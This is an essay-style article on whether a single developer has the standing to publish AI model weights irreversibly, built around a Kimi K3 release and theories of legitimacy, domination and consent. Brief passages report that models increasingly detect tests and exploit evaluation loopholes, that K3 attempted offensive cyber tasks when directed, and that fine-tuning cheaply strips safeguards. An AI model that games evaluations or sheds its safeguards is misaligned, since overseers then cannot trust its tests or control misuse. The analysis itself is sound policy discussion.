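# Whether one developer may make an irreversible AI release that binds later generations

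## What an irreversible AI release is and who decides on it

An irreversible AI release is the publication of an AI model, or of a method for building one, that its author can no longer recall, correct or monitor. Companies make most of these releases, but a university laboratory or a lone researcher can also make one. Usually the author puts the model, a large file of numbers, on a public website and strangers download it. Once enough of them have copies, neither the author nor a court or government can get the copies back.

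One organisation typically makes the decision, but its effects may outlast everyone who took part in it. People not yet born will live with the result and be unable to reverse it. Whether a single actor can have the standing to make that choice, meaning whatever entitles it rather than someone else to decide, is a question for political philosophy. The answer depends partly on what the developer gives up by publishing, which is a technical question.

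### Weights, hosted models and open weights

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program. The program turns a user's text into numbers, does arithmetic on them with the weights, and turns the result back into text. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the parameters that define how a model behaves, and as the product of a very resource-intensive training process. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's output. This is expensive, but anyone who has the finished weights can skip it, and copying them costs almost nothing.

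A developer can host a model, keeping its weights (the numbers that make up the model) on machines the developer controls while users send in text over the internet and get text back. Or it can release open weights, publishing those numbers so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Open weights are less than open source in the traditional sense. Özcan and colleagues point out that many releases that developers call "open" leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

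Some arrangements fall between open and closed, such as giving the weights only to approved applicants. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, places them on a spectrum and concedes that a simple contrast between open and closed is reductive. He still finds one sharp boundary, the point at which the public can download the weights. After that, the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, update its safety filters, cut off access or shut the whole system down.

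| Power | Hosted model | Open weights, once copies circulate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Every request passes through the developer's servers, so its staff can look for misuse | Requests stay on the user's own machine |
| Patch | The developer changes the filters or the weights, and all users get the new version | The developer can publish a corrected version, which helps only where people choose to install it |
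| Revoke | The developer closes a user's account | The developer has no switch to turn; at most it can sue over a breach of the licence |
| Withdraw | The developer turns the service off and nobody can use the model | The developer can delete its own upload, and everyone else's copy keeps working |

Losing the power to patch is probably the most serious of these losses, because developers often learn about faults late. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could escape notice before deployment. A host that discovers one three months after deployment can still patch the model.

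Open weights also make it easier to remove the developer's safeguards. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new examples, and Özcan and colleagues report that this can remove safeguards with minimal cost and effort. They add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage.

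### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company, founded in 2023, whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent. On 16 July 2026 it launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, as a hosted service, and announced on its Kimi website that it would release the full weights by 27 July. It met that deadline. K3 was therefore available only as a hosted service for eleven days, and the case shows fairly clearly what changed when Moonshot released the weights.

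While K3 was only a hosted model, Moonshot controlled who could use it. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the company stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. It could have done the same for safety, and two government bodies gave it some reason to consider that. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the hosted model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

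*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed well below the leading American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. It also beat GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills, which averaged step 11. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations when the testers directed it to. The developer of a hosted model could fix this for every user, but after 27 July any fix to K3 could reach only the people who chose to install it.

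UK AISI and CAISI reported their measurements but did not rule on whether Moonshot might publish, and neither body had the power to do so. Approval windows for new models remain voluntary, as Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes. The White House accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips improperly and of training K3 on the outputs of Fable, a model from the American developer Anthropic. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that Washington threatened sanctions. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry dismissed such threats as baseless. The Chinese government could presumably have stopped a Beijing company from publishing. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and hosted models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus on content control, intellectual property and user rights.

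So the decision was Moonshot's. According to *China's Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the company's public reasons were that open weights lower the barrier to using AI, drive innovation and give users more control over their own data. Moonshot also had business reasons. The newsletter Interconnected recounts that its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the weights of later generations. Openness then won it users and publicity, and let other firms supply the computing power it lacked. By the time of K3, every major Moonshot release since Kimi K2, a year earlier, had been open-weight, according to City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026).

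Developers outside China also decide for themselves whether their own releases are acceptable. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the larger one on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to Zhang, the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the company's own report concluded that the release could add new biological risk. OpenAI weighed that finding itself and decided to publish the weights.

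Moonshot published more than K3's weights on 27 July. Hugging Face, the site where developers usually post open models, lists K3 as 118 files totalling 1.56 terabytes, with the weights split into 96 parts. Moonshot also released tools for operating AI agents at scale and parts of the software it uses to run the model efficiently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that the release included a 47-page technical report on how the company trained K3 and what obstacles it met. Moonshot did not release its complete training data.

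Moonshot AI's licence allows anyone, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, redistribute and sell the model. Users must obey applicable laws, and every copy must carry Moonshot's copyright and permission notice. Two further conditions apply only to large commercial users. A company that sells access to language models and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use. The licence has no clause for recalling the model, and it disclaims all liability for what users do with it.

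Copies of K3 spread at once. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted on release day that seven providers were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. After that, Moonshot would have changed little by deleting its own upload. If the accusation against Moonshot is true, Anthropic could sue, but a lawsuit would not recall the weights. Chatham House judges that threats of sanctions over intellectual property do nothing to limit the capabilities of models already in circulation.

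American officials may not even have the power to forbid downloads. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, an export-control specialist who served in the Biden administration, for the view that a download might legally count as an exempt transfer of "information", so courts might strike down a ban. The government could more easily regulate the big hosting companies, because the new licence requires them to sign a contract with Moonshot and a government can prohibit contracts. That gives Washington some control over who sells K3 in the United States, which American firms and officials were arguing about at the time, but it gives no one control over copies on private servers.

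Licence terms also don't stop people who intend to ignore them. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models, though Meta's licence expressly prohibited this.

### Leaks, thefts and published methods

A model's weights can also get out without anyone in charge deciding to publish them. An employee or outside tester with access can leak them, or an intruder can steal them. Zhang lists stronger security against theft among the measures that developers may take. The result is the same as a deliberate release, except that the developer may not know who has the copies. The developer made its decision earlier, when it chose to build the model and how much to spend on protecting it.

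Publishing a method is a different kind of release. Readers still need computers, data and skilled staff to use the method, so the effect arrives later and reaches fewer people. But a method may stay useful long after any particular model is outdated, because others can apply it to bigger models. Moonshot's technical report is an example. The company claims that K3's design gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computing as its predecessor did. If that is right, competitors can benefit from the report without using the weights.

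Moonshot is accused of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one and would be another route to an irreversible release. If Moonshot did distil Anthropic's Fable, some of Fable's capabilities passed into K3's public weights even though Fable's own weights stayed with Anthropic. The evidence is thin. The Decoder suggests that K3's comparatively weak results in mathematics and cyber tasks could be a sign of distillation, but that is far from proof, and Moonshot had not publicly answered the accusation when K3's weights appeared.

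It is reasonable to treat an AI release as permanent, since copies persist and the loss of control over them is certain to last. How much that loss matters will vary from model to model and will often shrink. Running the copies takes equipment. K3 is far too large for an ordinary PC, and Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* expects that cloud providers and larger companies will be the first to offer it at scale. Models also age quickly. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June 2026, but K3 had overtaken it by July, and within a few decades hardly anyone may want to run either. However, old models may also become easier to run, since hardware has tended to get cheaper and a model that needs a rack of servers today may need much less later on. An old model can still do everything it could do on the day of its release,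 and whether that remains dangerous depends on how far defences have improved in the meantime.

### What it means to bind later generations

The phrase "binding later generations" can refer to several relations between the living and the unborn, and an argument that works for one may not work for another.

In the weakest sense, binding later generations just means affecting them. Nearly everything people do affects those who come later, including planting trees, moving to another country and having children. A release of weights does so through how people use and misuse the model and what they build on it. If affecting someone always required a special right, people could do almost nothing, so it would be odd to object to a release on this ground alone.

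Foreclosure is more specific than irreversibility. It is the permanent removal of an option that later people would otherwise have had. The hunters who killed the last great auks foreclosed every later generation's option of living alongside them. An AI release forecloses a few options, all of them about the model itself. Later people can no longer keep its weights unpublished, hold them back until somebody has repaired a fault, restrict them to hospitals, or withdraw them after a disaster.

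The size of this loss to later people depends on the model. For K3 it looks modest, since on the evidence of July 2026 more capable systems already existed and few people may ever wish that K3 had stayed private. The option of keeping a model private would be very valuable if the model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The loss also includes only options that later people "would otherwise have had", so it is smaller if another developer was about to publish something equivalent. A release can also add options. Scholars in fifty years will be able to study K3 directly, which they could not do with a hosted model that its owner had deleted.

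Releasing a model's weights also differs from commanding later generations, as a parliament tries to do when it passes an enforceable law and forbids all its successors to repeal it. A release contains no order. Nobody born in 2070 will have to run K3 or pay for it, and no official will punish them for ignoring it. The licence comes closest to a command, with its rules about contracts and displayed names. But those rules apply only to people who choose to use the model commercially and on a large scale, and they depend on copyright law, which later legislatures can rewrite.

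An irreversible AI release affects later generations and closes off something for them, but it does not command them. Some of the oldest complaints about the power of the dead over the living are about laws, so they need some adjustment before they apply to a file. This difference offers defenders of open weights only limited comfort, because it also leaves later generations with nothing to repeal. People who inherit a bad law can repeal or disobey it, and sooner or later they usually do, but people who inherit a circulating file have no comparable remedy.

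### The right to decide and the quality of the decision

Legitimacy is an actor's right to make a decision for others, which is separate from whether the decision is good. Two invented cases show how a release's legitimacy can differ from its merit.

Suppose a technician works for a company with a very good model for reading medical scans. After proper deliberation, the company decides to keep the weights private. She disagrees, copies them and posts them online. Clinics that could never have afforded the service begin to catch tumours earlier, and nobody ever finds a harmful use for the model. Her colleagues could acknowledge all of these benefits and still object, because the decision was not hers to make.

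Suppose that a national parliament has paid for a model. It holds public hearings, listens to the people who tested the model, and votes by a wide margin to publish the weights. Two years later, a criminal gang uses the model to knock out a regional power grid in a way that none of the testers foresaw. If the parliament had the right to decide, the victims can say that its decision was bad or unlucky, but not that the decision belonged to someone else. Whether any parliament could have that right with respect to foreigners and the unborn is a harder question.

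A consequentialist will reply that only results matter, and that a "right to decide" is shorthand for our experience of who tends to decide well. Competence and care may well be part of what gives an actor the right, and a parliament that had refused to hear the testers would have had a weaker claim. But somebody has to settle who decides before the results are known. People can usually correct matters after the wrong actor has gone ahead, but they can't undo an irreversible release, so asking who may decide is only useful before it happens.

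Much of the public argument about K3 did not address whether Moonshot was entitled to release the weights permanently. UK AISI and CAISI's test scores bear on how much harm the release might do, and Moonshot's remarks about innovation and users' control of their data bear on how much good it might do. The White House's allegation is closer to the question, since it concerns whether Moonshot came by its model honestly, but a court ruling either way would not settle it. A company that had built all of K3 itself, on lawfully bought chips, would indisputably own the weights, and one could still ask whether ownership entitled it to publish them permanently.

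## Whether a private developer needs anyone's authority

Moonshot owned K3's weights, or at least claimed to, and owners don't usually need permission to give their things away. The argument that a developer may still not publish weights on its own authority runs as follows:

1. A release that forecloses options for everyone who comes later is an exercise of power over those people.
2. Whoever exercises such power needs authorisation from the people under it, or has to be under their control.
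3. A single developer has no such authorisation and is under no such control.
4. So a single developer lacks the standing to make the release.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks Moonshot was entitled to publish K3 has to reject at least one of them.

The third premise is the least controversial, but a developer could reasonably reply that legislatures know people publish software and have mostly chosen not to forbid it, so a company that stays within the law has their permission. This reply would have some force if a legislature had debated permanent releases of powerful models and decided to leave them to developers. But a legislature that has never discussed such releases hasn't delegated the decision to anyone. Even explicit permission would come from the voters of one country in one decade, and whether they can decide for everybody else is a general problem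 of democratic authority.

### Publishing as a private liberty

Defenders of private liberty reject the first premise. They can say that Moonshot only put a file on a website and gave nobody an order.

Some philosophers of law think the absence of an order matters a great deal. Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) argue that the dead can subject the living to their will through law. For this to happen, the dead must have meant to guide later behaviour, and later officials must treat the old rules as binding and have the power to enforce them. They contrast this with the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Latham Sholes introduced in the 1870s. Better layouts may exist, but switching would no longer be worthwhile. Sholes has constrained a vast number of typists, but it would be strange to call them subject to his will, because he never told them to do anything. Gosseries, in *Can We Rule the Future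 (and Does It Matter)?*, stresses that no generation can enforce its rules on people it never overlaps with. If even legislators struggle to rule the future, a company that publishes a file seems unlikely to do so.

History also appears to support the private-liberty view, but only in part. Nobody voted on the steam engine or the telephone, and the world would be much poorer if inventors had needed everyone's permission. But many countries forbid companies to sell a new drug or start up a nuclear reactor until an official body has approved it. Societies have mostly left inventors alone where they expected to be able to deal with any trouble afterwards, and that expectation is weaker for an irreversible release.

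Open-source developers hold, as a principle, that people shouldn't need permission to use software. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, quotes the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source software, on the freedom to use a system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission". The chapter also reports the argument that open models disperse power. Many of their developers work from "dorm rooms and dining tables", and they might give up if a regulator held them responsible for everything strangers did with their work. Requiring every publisher to get authorisation could therefore do the most harm to developers with the fewest resources and leave the field to a few rich companies.

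That is a good reason to worry about badly designed rules, but it doesn't show that a developer may decide alone. A developer can share a tool widely without sharing the decision to release it. Moonshot let everyone with enough hardware use K3 but gave them no say in whether it should be public. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* appeals to the same democratic values to argue that everyone should help govern AI because it will affect everyone.

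### Code as speech

Publishing is also speech, and people ordinarily decide for themselves whether to speak. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, applied this idea to software in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper, in source code (the form of a program that people write and read), and later in plain English instructions. The State Department told him that Snuffle counted as a munition and that he would need a licence to "export" any of these descriptions.

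The government later moved such licences to the Commerce Department, whose rules treated posting encryption code online as an export if foreigners could reach it. The rules generally exempted the same code on paper. Officials judged each application on whether it was consistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants couldn't challenge the outcome in court.

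Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, held that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. She reasoned that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to state ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. The government replied that code can also control a machine. Fletcher did not accept that "one drop" of this functionality removes the code's constitutional protection. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this could hardly entitle officials to license speech.

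The ruling has less legal force than its fame suggests. The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999, after a majority of its active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The opinion's reasoning also covers published methods much better than it covers weights. Fletcher relied on the fact that people are meant to read source code and that a computer can't use it until another program translates it. The same is clearly true of Moonshot's 47-page technical report. But nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights, and a computer needs only a fairly short program to run them. Researchers study weights with special tools, so weights may have some expressive use, but most people who download a model want to run it.

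Fletcher also did not rule out all licensing. She objected to giving officials unlimited discretion and no deadline. Under the precedents she followed, a licensing scheme might survive if it imposed only a brief delay, allowed prompt review by a court and required the government to prove its case.

The moral reason for letting speakers decide what to say, which underlies the law, is that speech normally affects people through their own judgement. They can disbelieve it, answer it or stop listening. A model that helped a criminal shut down a hospital's computers could harm the patients without persuading them of anything. The argument from speech is therefore strong for the part of a release that informs people, and much weaker for what the model does to people who never read its output.

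Property rights support the developer's case even less. Ownership determines who may use a thing and who must leave it alone, but it doesn't entitle the owner to use it in ways that endanger others. For example, someone who owns a dam and the water behind it may not flood the valley below.

### Himmelreich's objections

Himmelreich (2022) criticizes the second premise in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposing the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that this participation meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing governance, and uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice. In his view, it also creates moral blind spots and other problems, and is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompted the demand.

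His first objection is the one that could defeat the case against the lone developer, because the second premise fails if private decisions about AI don't need legitimation. He seems right about most such decisions, since a firm that trains a model to sort its own invoices isn't ruling anyone. It's much less clear that this holds for a permanent release that affects people who have no dealings with the firm.

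The objection about duplication does little to weaken the second premise in K3's case, because UK AISI and CAISI could measure the model's skill at cyberattacks but could not stop its release. Himmelreich also doesn't want to leave developers in sole charge. He recommends improving the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that already make collective decisions, which seems to support having a good regulator more than it defends Moonshot.

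In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, though they grant that it may have real drawbacks. Either side in this dispute can deny that a company's decision becomes legitimate just because a referendum would be clumsy.

### Power without commands

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) argues that power doesn't require orders. Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, holds that one agent has power over another when the first can significantly affect the second's interests, options, or beliefs and desires, and the second can't do the same in return. Removing or creating an option is enough. In its virtual world, for example, Meta put a four-foot boundary around each user's figure. The boundary made it impossible for others to crowd or assault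 the figure, without Meta forbidding anything.

Lazar also gives a rough test for such power. Someone has it if they can substantially affect another person, could have done otherwise, and are not effectively controlled by anyone else. Moonshot could have kept K3 as a hosted service, so it meets the last two conditions if the Chinese government left the choice to the company, as it appears to have done. Whether it meets the first depends on how much K3 affects anyone's life. Later generations can do nothing to Moonshot in return.

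Lazar's definition seems to make almost everyone powerful, including a popular novelist who changes what readers want and Sholes, who changed the options of people who type. He also measures power by how large and lasting the effects are, how much of a person's life they reach, and how many people one agent has power over. Sholes affected an enormous number of people very slightly, in one narrow activity. K3 seems closer to Sholes than to a tyrant, at least on the evidence of July 2026. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would score high on every measure, because Lazar counts exposure to risk as well as actual harm. The first premise is therefore true of some releases and close to false of others.

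Lazar asks what any exercise of power is for, how it is exercised, and who exercises it. Showing that power serves good ends answers only the first question. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, contact-tracing apps could work properly on most phones only through a Bluetooth protocol built by Google and Apple. The companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support the manual tracing that health authorities were doing. Lazar sets aside whether this was the right balance, but finds it implausible that the companies, rather than the health authorities of democratic countries, had the authority to decide.

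The comparison with an irreversible release is inexact because Google and Apple kept control of their protocol and could have changed it in an update. Lazar's safeguards on how an agent exercises power, such as letting people contest decisions and removing those who persistently misbehave, also require somebody to still be in charge. Nobody is in charge of published weights, so a developer that wants to meet those standards has to do so before publication.

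Lazar's position is also more moderate than the four-step argument might suggest. He thinks power raises a presumptive objection that good results may sometimes outweigh but don't remove. So a developer could lack standing and still be right to publish in an emergency.

### Justification and legitimacy

In his 1999 article "Justification and Legitimacy", the political philosopher A. John Simmons explained why good results don't remove the objection. Justifying a state, in his sense, means showing that having it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. Showing that it is legitimate means showing that it has a right to impose duties on particular people and make them comply. A state could be excellent and still lack that right over a given person. Simmons thinks only consent could give a state this right, and that hardly any existing state has the consent of most of its citizens.

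All of Moonshot's public reasons for releasing K3 are justifications in this sense. They don't connect Moonshot in particular with the people whose options it removed. Any other company, including one that had stolen the file, could have given the same reasons for publishing it.

But Simmons was writing about states, which demand obedience. Moonshot demands none, so his distinction can't show that a publisher needs legitimacy, only that good results won't provide it if one does. His standard is also so strict that nearly every government fails it, and a developer might reasonably ask why developers should have to meet it.

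*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) offers a more flexible standard that avoids that trouble. The paper deals with automated decision systems, such as software that scores defendants before trial. It holds that private power needs legitimation because it affects people's jobs, healthcare and liberty much as state power does, but that the right method depends on the kind of power and how burdensome the process would be. On this view, not every model needs a referendum, and a weak one may need hardly any process.

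Beckman (2025) argues in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future* that a claim to represent others can sometimes be democratically legitimate even if those people never authorised it. This argument could support a body that speaks for later generations, but it doesn't obviously help a company that has never claimed to speak for anyone except itself.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test of authority that doesn't depend on consent. On this test, one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the first person's directives than by deciding for herself. A swimmer who wants to stay alive, for example, does well to obey the lifeguard's flags, because the lifeguard knows the currents. Raz added that the test doesn't settle matters where deciding for oneself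 is more important than deciding correctly. So even an algorithm that predicted happy marriages very accurately would not have authority over whom anyone marries.

A developer can't literally meet this test for people not yet born, because it gives them no directives to follow. The closest equivalent is to ask whether later people will better satisfy their own reasons if the developer has already made the choice than if they could still make it themselves. Some of those reasons are easy to predict, since people in 2100 will want to avoid epidemics and find tumours early. A developer that published a model for reading medical scans, with no known way for the model to cause serious harm, could plausibly argue that it had served them well.

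The developer's case is much harder to make when the risk is serious. The lifeguard has authority because she knows more than the swimmer. A developer usually knows more about its new model than anyone else alive, but people in 2050 will know how the model behaved for a quarter of a century and what defences they have, so they will be the experts on most questions about their own situation. The developer could reply that some people will die if it waits. That will sometimes be true, but they will mainly be people alive today.

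Authority in Raz's sense is also conditional, unlike an irreversible release. If a new lifeguard turns out to be incompetent, she loses her claim to the swimmers' obedience and they can ignore the flags. A developer's release doesn't depend on any claim to obedience, so it still binds later generations if the developer's judgement turns out to be bad.

### Domination by people long dead

The other main support for the second premise comes from neorepublican philosophers, who take freedom to be the absence of domination. In their sense, a person is dominated if she is subject to a power that can interfere with her and that she cannot control. Philip Pettit, who developed the most influential version, thinks that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind. If that is right, a developer would wrong later people whose prospects depended on its goodwill,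 even if it did not harm them.

In *What's wrong with the presentist bias?*, Anja Karnein (2023) applies the idea to generations. She reserves the charge of domination for "purpose-determining" issues, on which earlier people could force later ones to spend a substantial share of their energies on inherited problems. She doesn't think later people need a voice in every decision that affects them. On present evidence, K3 is nowhere near this line. But if a model made engineered epidemics so easy that every later society had to monitor its laboratories, filter its air and keep vaccine factories on permanent standby, earlier people would have determined much of what later people had to do with their lives.

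Ludvig Beckman is more sceptical. In *Power and future people's freedom* (2016), he argues that emitting greenhouse gases may hurt future people badly but does not dominate them. Suffering from what someone did is different from being subject to their capacity to interfere. He illustrates the difference with a doomsday device set to go off at random. Everyone within range has already lost the option of a life without fear, and some will lose much more. But they are not subject to potential interference, because nobody is left to decide whether to interfere.

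Published weights resemble that device in one respect: the developer has power over later people only until the release. Irreversibility makes a release more worrying, but on Beckman's account the worry should not be called domination, because a master who could not change his mind would no longer be exercising a master's discretion.

Beckman thinks an entrenched constitution can dominate later generations under certain conditions, and he concludes that even clauses meant to protect those generations from climate change may do so. By the same reasoning, a permanent constitutional ban on open weights would come closer to domination than releasing a model would.

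A release may still produce domination of a more ordinary kind, between people who are alive at the same time. If anyone in 2070 can run a model that helps to build a weapon, then everyone in 2070 is to some extent at the mercy of strangers they can't control. The developer, long dead by then, would have supplied the means of domination but would not be the one dominating. This seems to me the most convincing use of the idea of domination, and it applies only to models dangerous in the hands of a few.

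A further objection to this whole line of argument is that every generation has unchecked power over the next. Parents and grandparents determine which languages their descendants grow up speaking, where the cities are, how large the debts are and which forests are left, and the unborn have no control over any of it. If uncontrolled power is domination, then every generation has dominated all later ones, and this is no special complaint against Moonshot. Domination may instead require something more, such as a master who can still intervene, in which case the release probably doesn't qualify.

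Ojanen (2019), in *Climate crisis, intergenerational domination and representation of future generations*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, argues that a generation with absolute power over posterity dominates it only if free to use that power arbitrarily. A generation could therefore stop dominating its successors by limiting itself. He recommends public deliberation in which people have to justify their decisions to posterity as if posterity were present.

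This makes domination a matter of how people decide, so it is no longer universal. But the living would still control the limits. A slave-owner whose neighbours keep him in check is safer to live under, but the slave controls neither him nor the neighbours. Corey Katz's *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity* (2019) similarly concludes of the theory as a whole that domination can extend coherently to posterity, but only under different definitions from those chosen by Pettit and his fellow neorepublican Frank Lovett. Ojanen has in effect replaced control by later people with accountability on their behalf. Someone could meet that weaker demand, but a company that answers to no one outside itself doesn't.

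Karnein's threshold also keeps the charge from applying to everything people inherit, since most of what they inherit doesn't take over their lives. But a release that made every later generation slightly less safe might never meet the threshold, and neither might any one of fifty such releases, even if together they did.

Irreversibility alone can't determine which decisions require authority, because many of the things one generation does to another are irreversible. Whether people can opt out is a more promising test, as long as it separates using a thing from living with its effects. People in 2070 can decline to run K3, but they can't avoid living among others who run whatever models they like. Being able to decline to run a model is enough if the model is harmless, but it offers little protection if the model is dangerous.

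One can state the complaint without referring to masters. Schmidt, in *The Freedom of Future People*, uses a liberal notion of freedom, which concerns the options people have. This suits foreclosure well and avoids the puzzle of how a dead person can be in charge. But on this version, the complaint fails if a release adds more valuable options than it removes, whoever made it. It therefore doesn't address the second premise, which was about whose decision it was rather than how good it was.

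### A printing press, a pathogen and a gene drive

Other technologies help show when the premises are plausible. Johannes Gutenberg introduced movable-type printing to Europe in the fifteenth century without asking anyone's permission, and hardly anyone thinks he wronged later generations. At the other extreme, a scientist would have no right to release a new contagious virus she had built, whatever she hoped to achieve.

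The gene drive, the most instructive of the three, is a stretch of engineered DNA that copies itself onto the matching chromosome. An animal with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to about half its offspring, but an animal with one copy of a gene drive passes it to nearly all of them. In an idealised population, with random mating, perfect copying and no harm to the carriers, a parent passes on a drive-free chromosome only if it inherited two of them. So if a share *w* of these chromosomes lacks the drive in one generation, the share in the next is *w*². Starting from 99 percent, the drive-free share falls to 28 percent after seven generations and to under 1 percent after nine. An ordinary gene that started at 1 percent and gave no advantage would stay at about 1 percent.

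Biologists have proposed using gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, a disease that kills several hundred thousand people a year. Suppose one laboratory has a working drive, correctly believes it would save most of those lives, and releases mosquitoes carrying it without telling anyone. The mosquitoes would cross national borders. A second drive might overwrite the first, but nobody could be sure of restoring the original population.

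Many people who would welcome the result would still say that the decision wasn't the laboratory's to make. Their objection is that one group changed an environment everyone in the region shares, and nobody there could refuse or undo the change. This objection can't depend on harm, since there is hardly any in this example.

| Case | Can anyone undo it? | Does it spread without further human choices? | Can unwilling people avoid the effects? | May one actor decide alone? |
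|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | No, once enough people know how | No, people have to print and read | Partly | Yes |
| Contagious synthetic virus | Very unlikely | Yes | No | No |
| Self-spreading gene drive | Perhaps in part | Yes | No | No, even if the result is good |
| Open weights like K3's | No | No, people have to run the model | Largely, on the evidence of July 2026 | Probably |
| Open weights that could guide an amateur to a pathogen | No | No, but one user may be enough | No | No |

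The printing press also shows that irreversibility alone doesn't mean a developer needs anyone's authority. By 1550 nobody could have uninvented printing, and nobody in Europe could entirely escape its consequences, which included religious pamphlets and the wars they contributed to. But those consequences resulted from the choices of many printers and readers, and rulers could respond to problems as they appeared with laws on libel and copyright.

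Irreversibility starts to matter when people also can't avoid the effects. Biologists have designed gene drives that should die out after several generations. If the laboratory had used one of those on an isolated island, with the residents' agreement, most of the objection would disappear. Their agreement would be far from enough for a drive that could reach a whole continent and stay there.

The virus's ability to spread by itself may matter less than it seems to. Suppose the scientist publishes a complete recipe for the virus but never makes it. The recipe can't infect anyone, and whoever follows it will bear most of the blame. But if only one reader in a hundred million would use it, a worldwide readership contains several such people, and their victims have no more chance to refuse than the victims of a leak. The need for a further human choice therefore protects people badly when one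 determined person can do the harm, though it protects them well when the harm takes the cooperation of thousands. Open weights always need that further choice to cause harm, so the risk from each model depends on how many people would have to choose badly and how much damage they could do.

A developer's built-in safeguards do little to change this. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* cites a finding by Palisade Research, a non-profit, that removing the guardrails from even the largest model it considered cost about 200 dollars.

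A developer that publishes alone therefore has to claim that its model is more like a press than like the recipe. This is true of many models, and the first premise has little force against releasing them. But the developer's own standing, and often its money, depends on the answer, and its tests can miss a dangerous capability. If it is wrong, it can't undo the release, and outsiders can check its judgement in time only if they get access to the model before the weights are public.

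## Consent of people not yet born

People alive today can at least ask to examine a model before its developer publishes the weights. People who will be born in 2050 can't ask, and they can't agree to the release either. Agreement matters a great deal in the ethics of risk. A doctor who tries an experimental drug on a patient without asking her wrongs the patient, even if she recovers. Applied to a release, the argument runs:

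1. It wrongs people to impose a serious, inescapable risk on them without their consent.
2. Some releases impose such a risk on later people.
3. Later people cannot consent to a release that happens before their birth.
4. So those releases wrong them.

K3 probably falls outside this argument, since its risk looks modest, but a model that taught amateurs to make pathogens would fall inside it.

### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

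Actual consent means saying yes while knowing roughly what one is agreeing to, which people not yet born cannot do. Requiring it would be a strange standard even if they could. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if a risk needs the actual consent of everyone it affects, each resident of a town can veto everyone else's driving and forbid the neighbours to heat their houses with coal. He calls the result a "society of stalemates".

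Tacit consent is agreement that people show by their conduct. John Locke thought that anyone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws while there. David Hume answered that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying on board, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

People born after a release are in much the same position as Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. They are born into a world where the weights already circulate, and they have no other world to move to. Someone who runs the model in 2070 may tacitly accept the risks of using it, but she hasn't accepted the risk that a stranger will use it to make a weapon. She also acts after the release, so she could at most forgive it, which is different from having authorised it.

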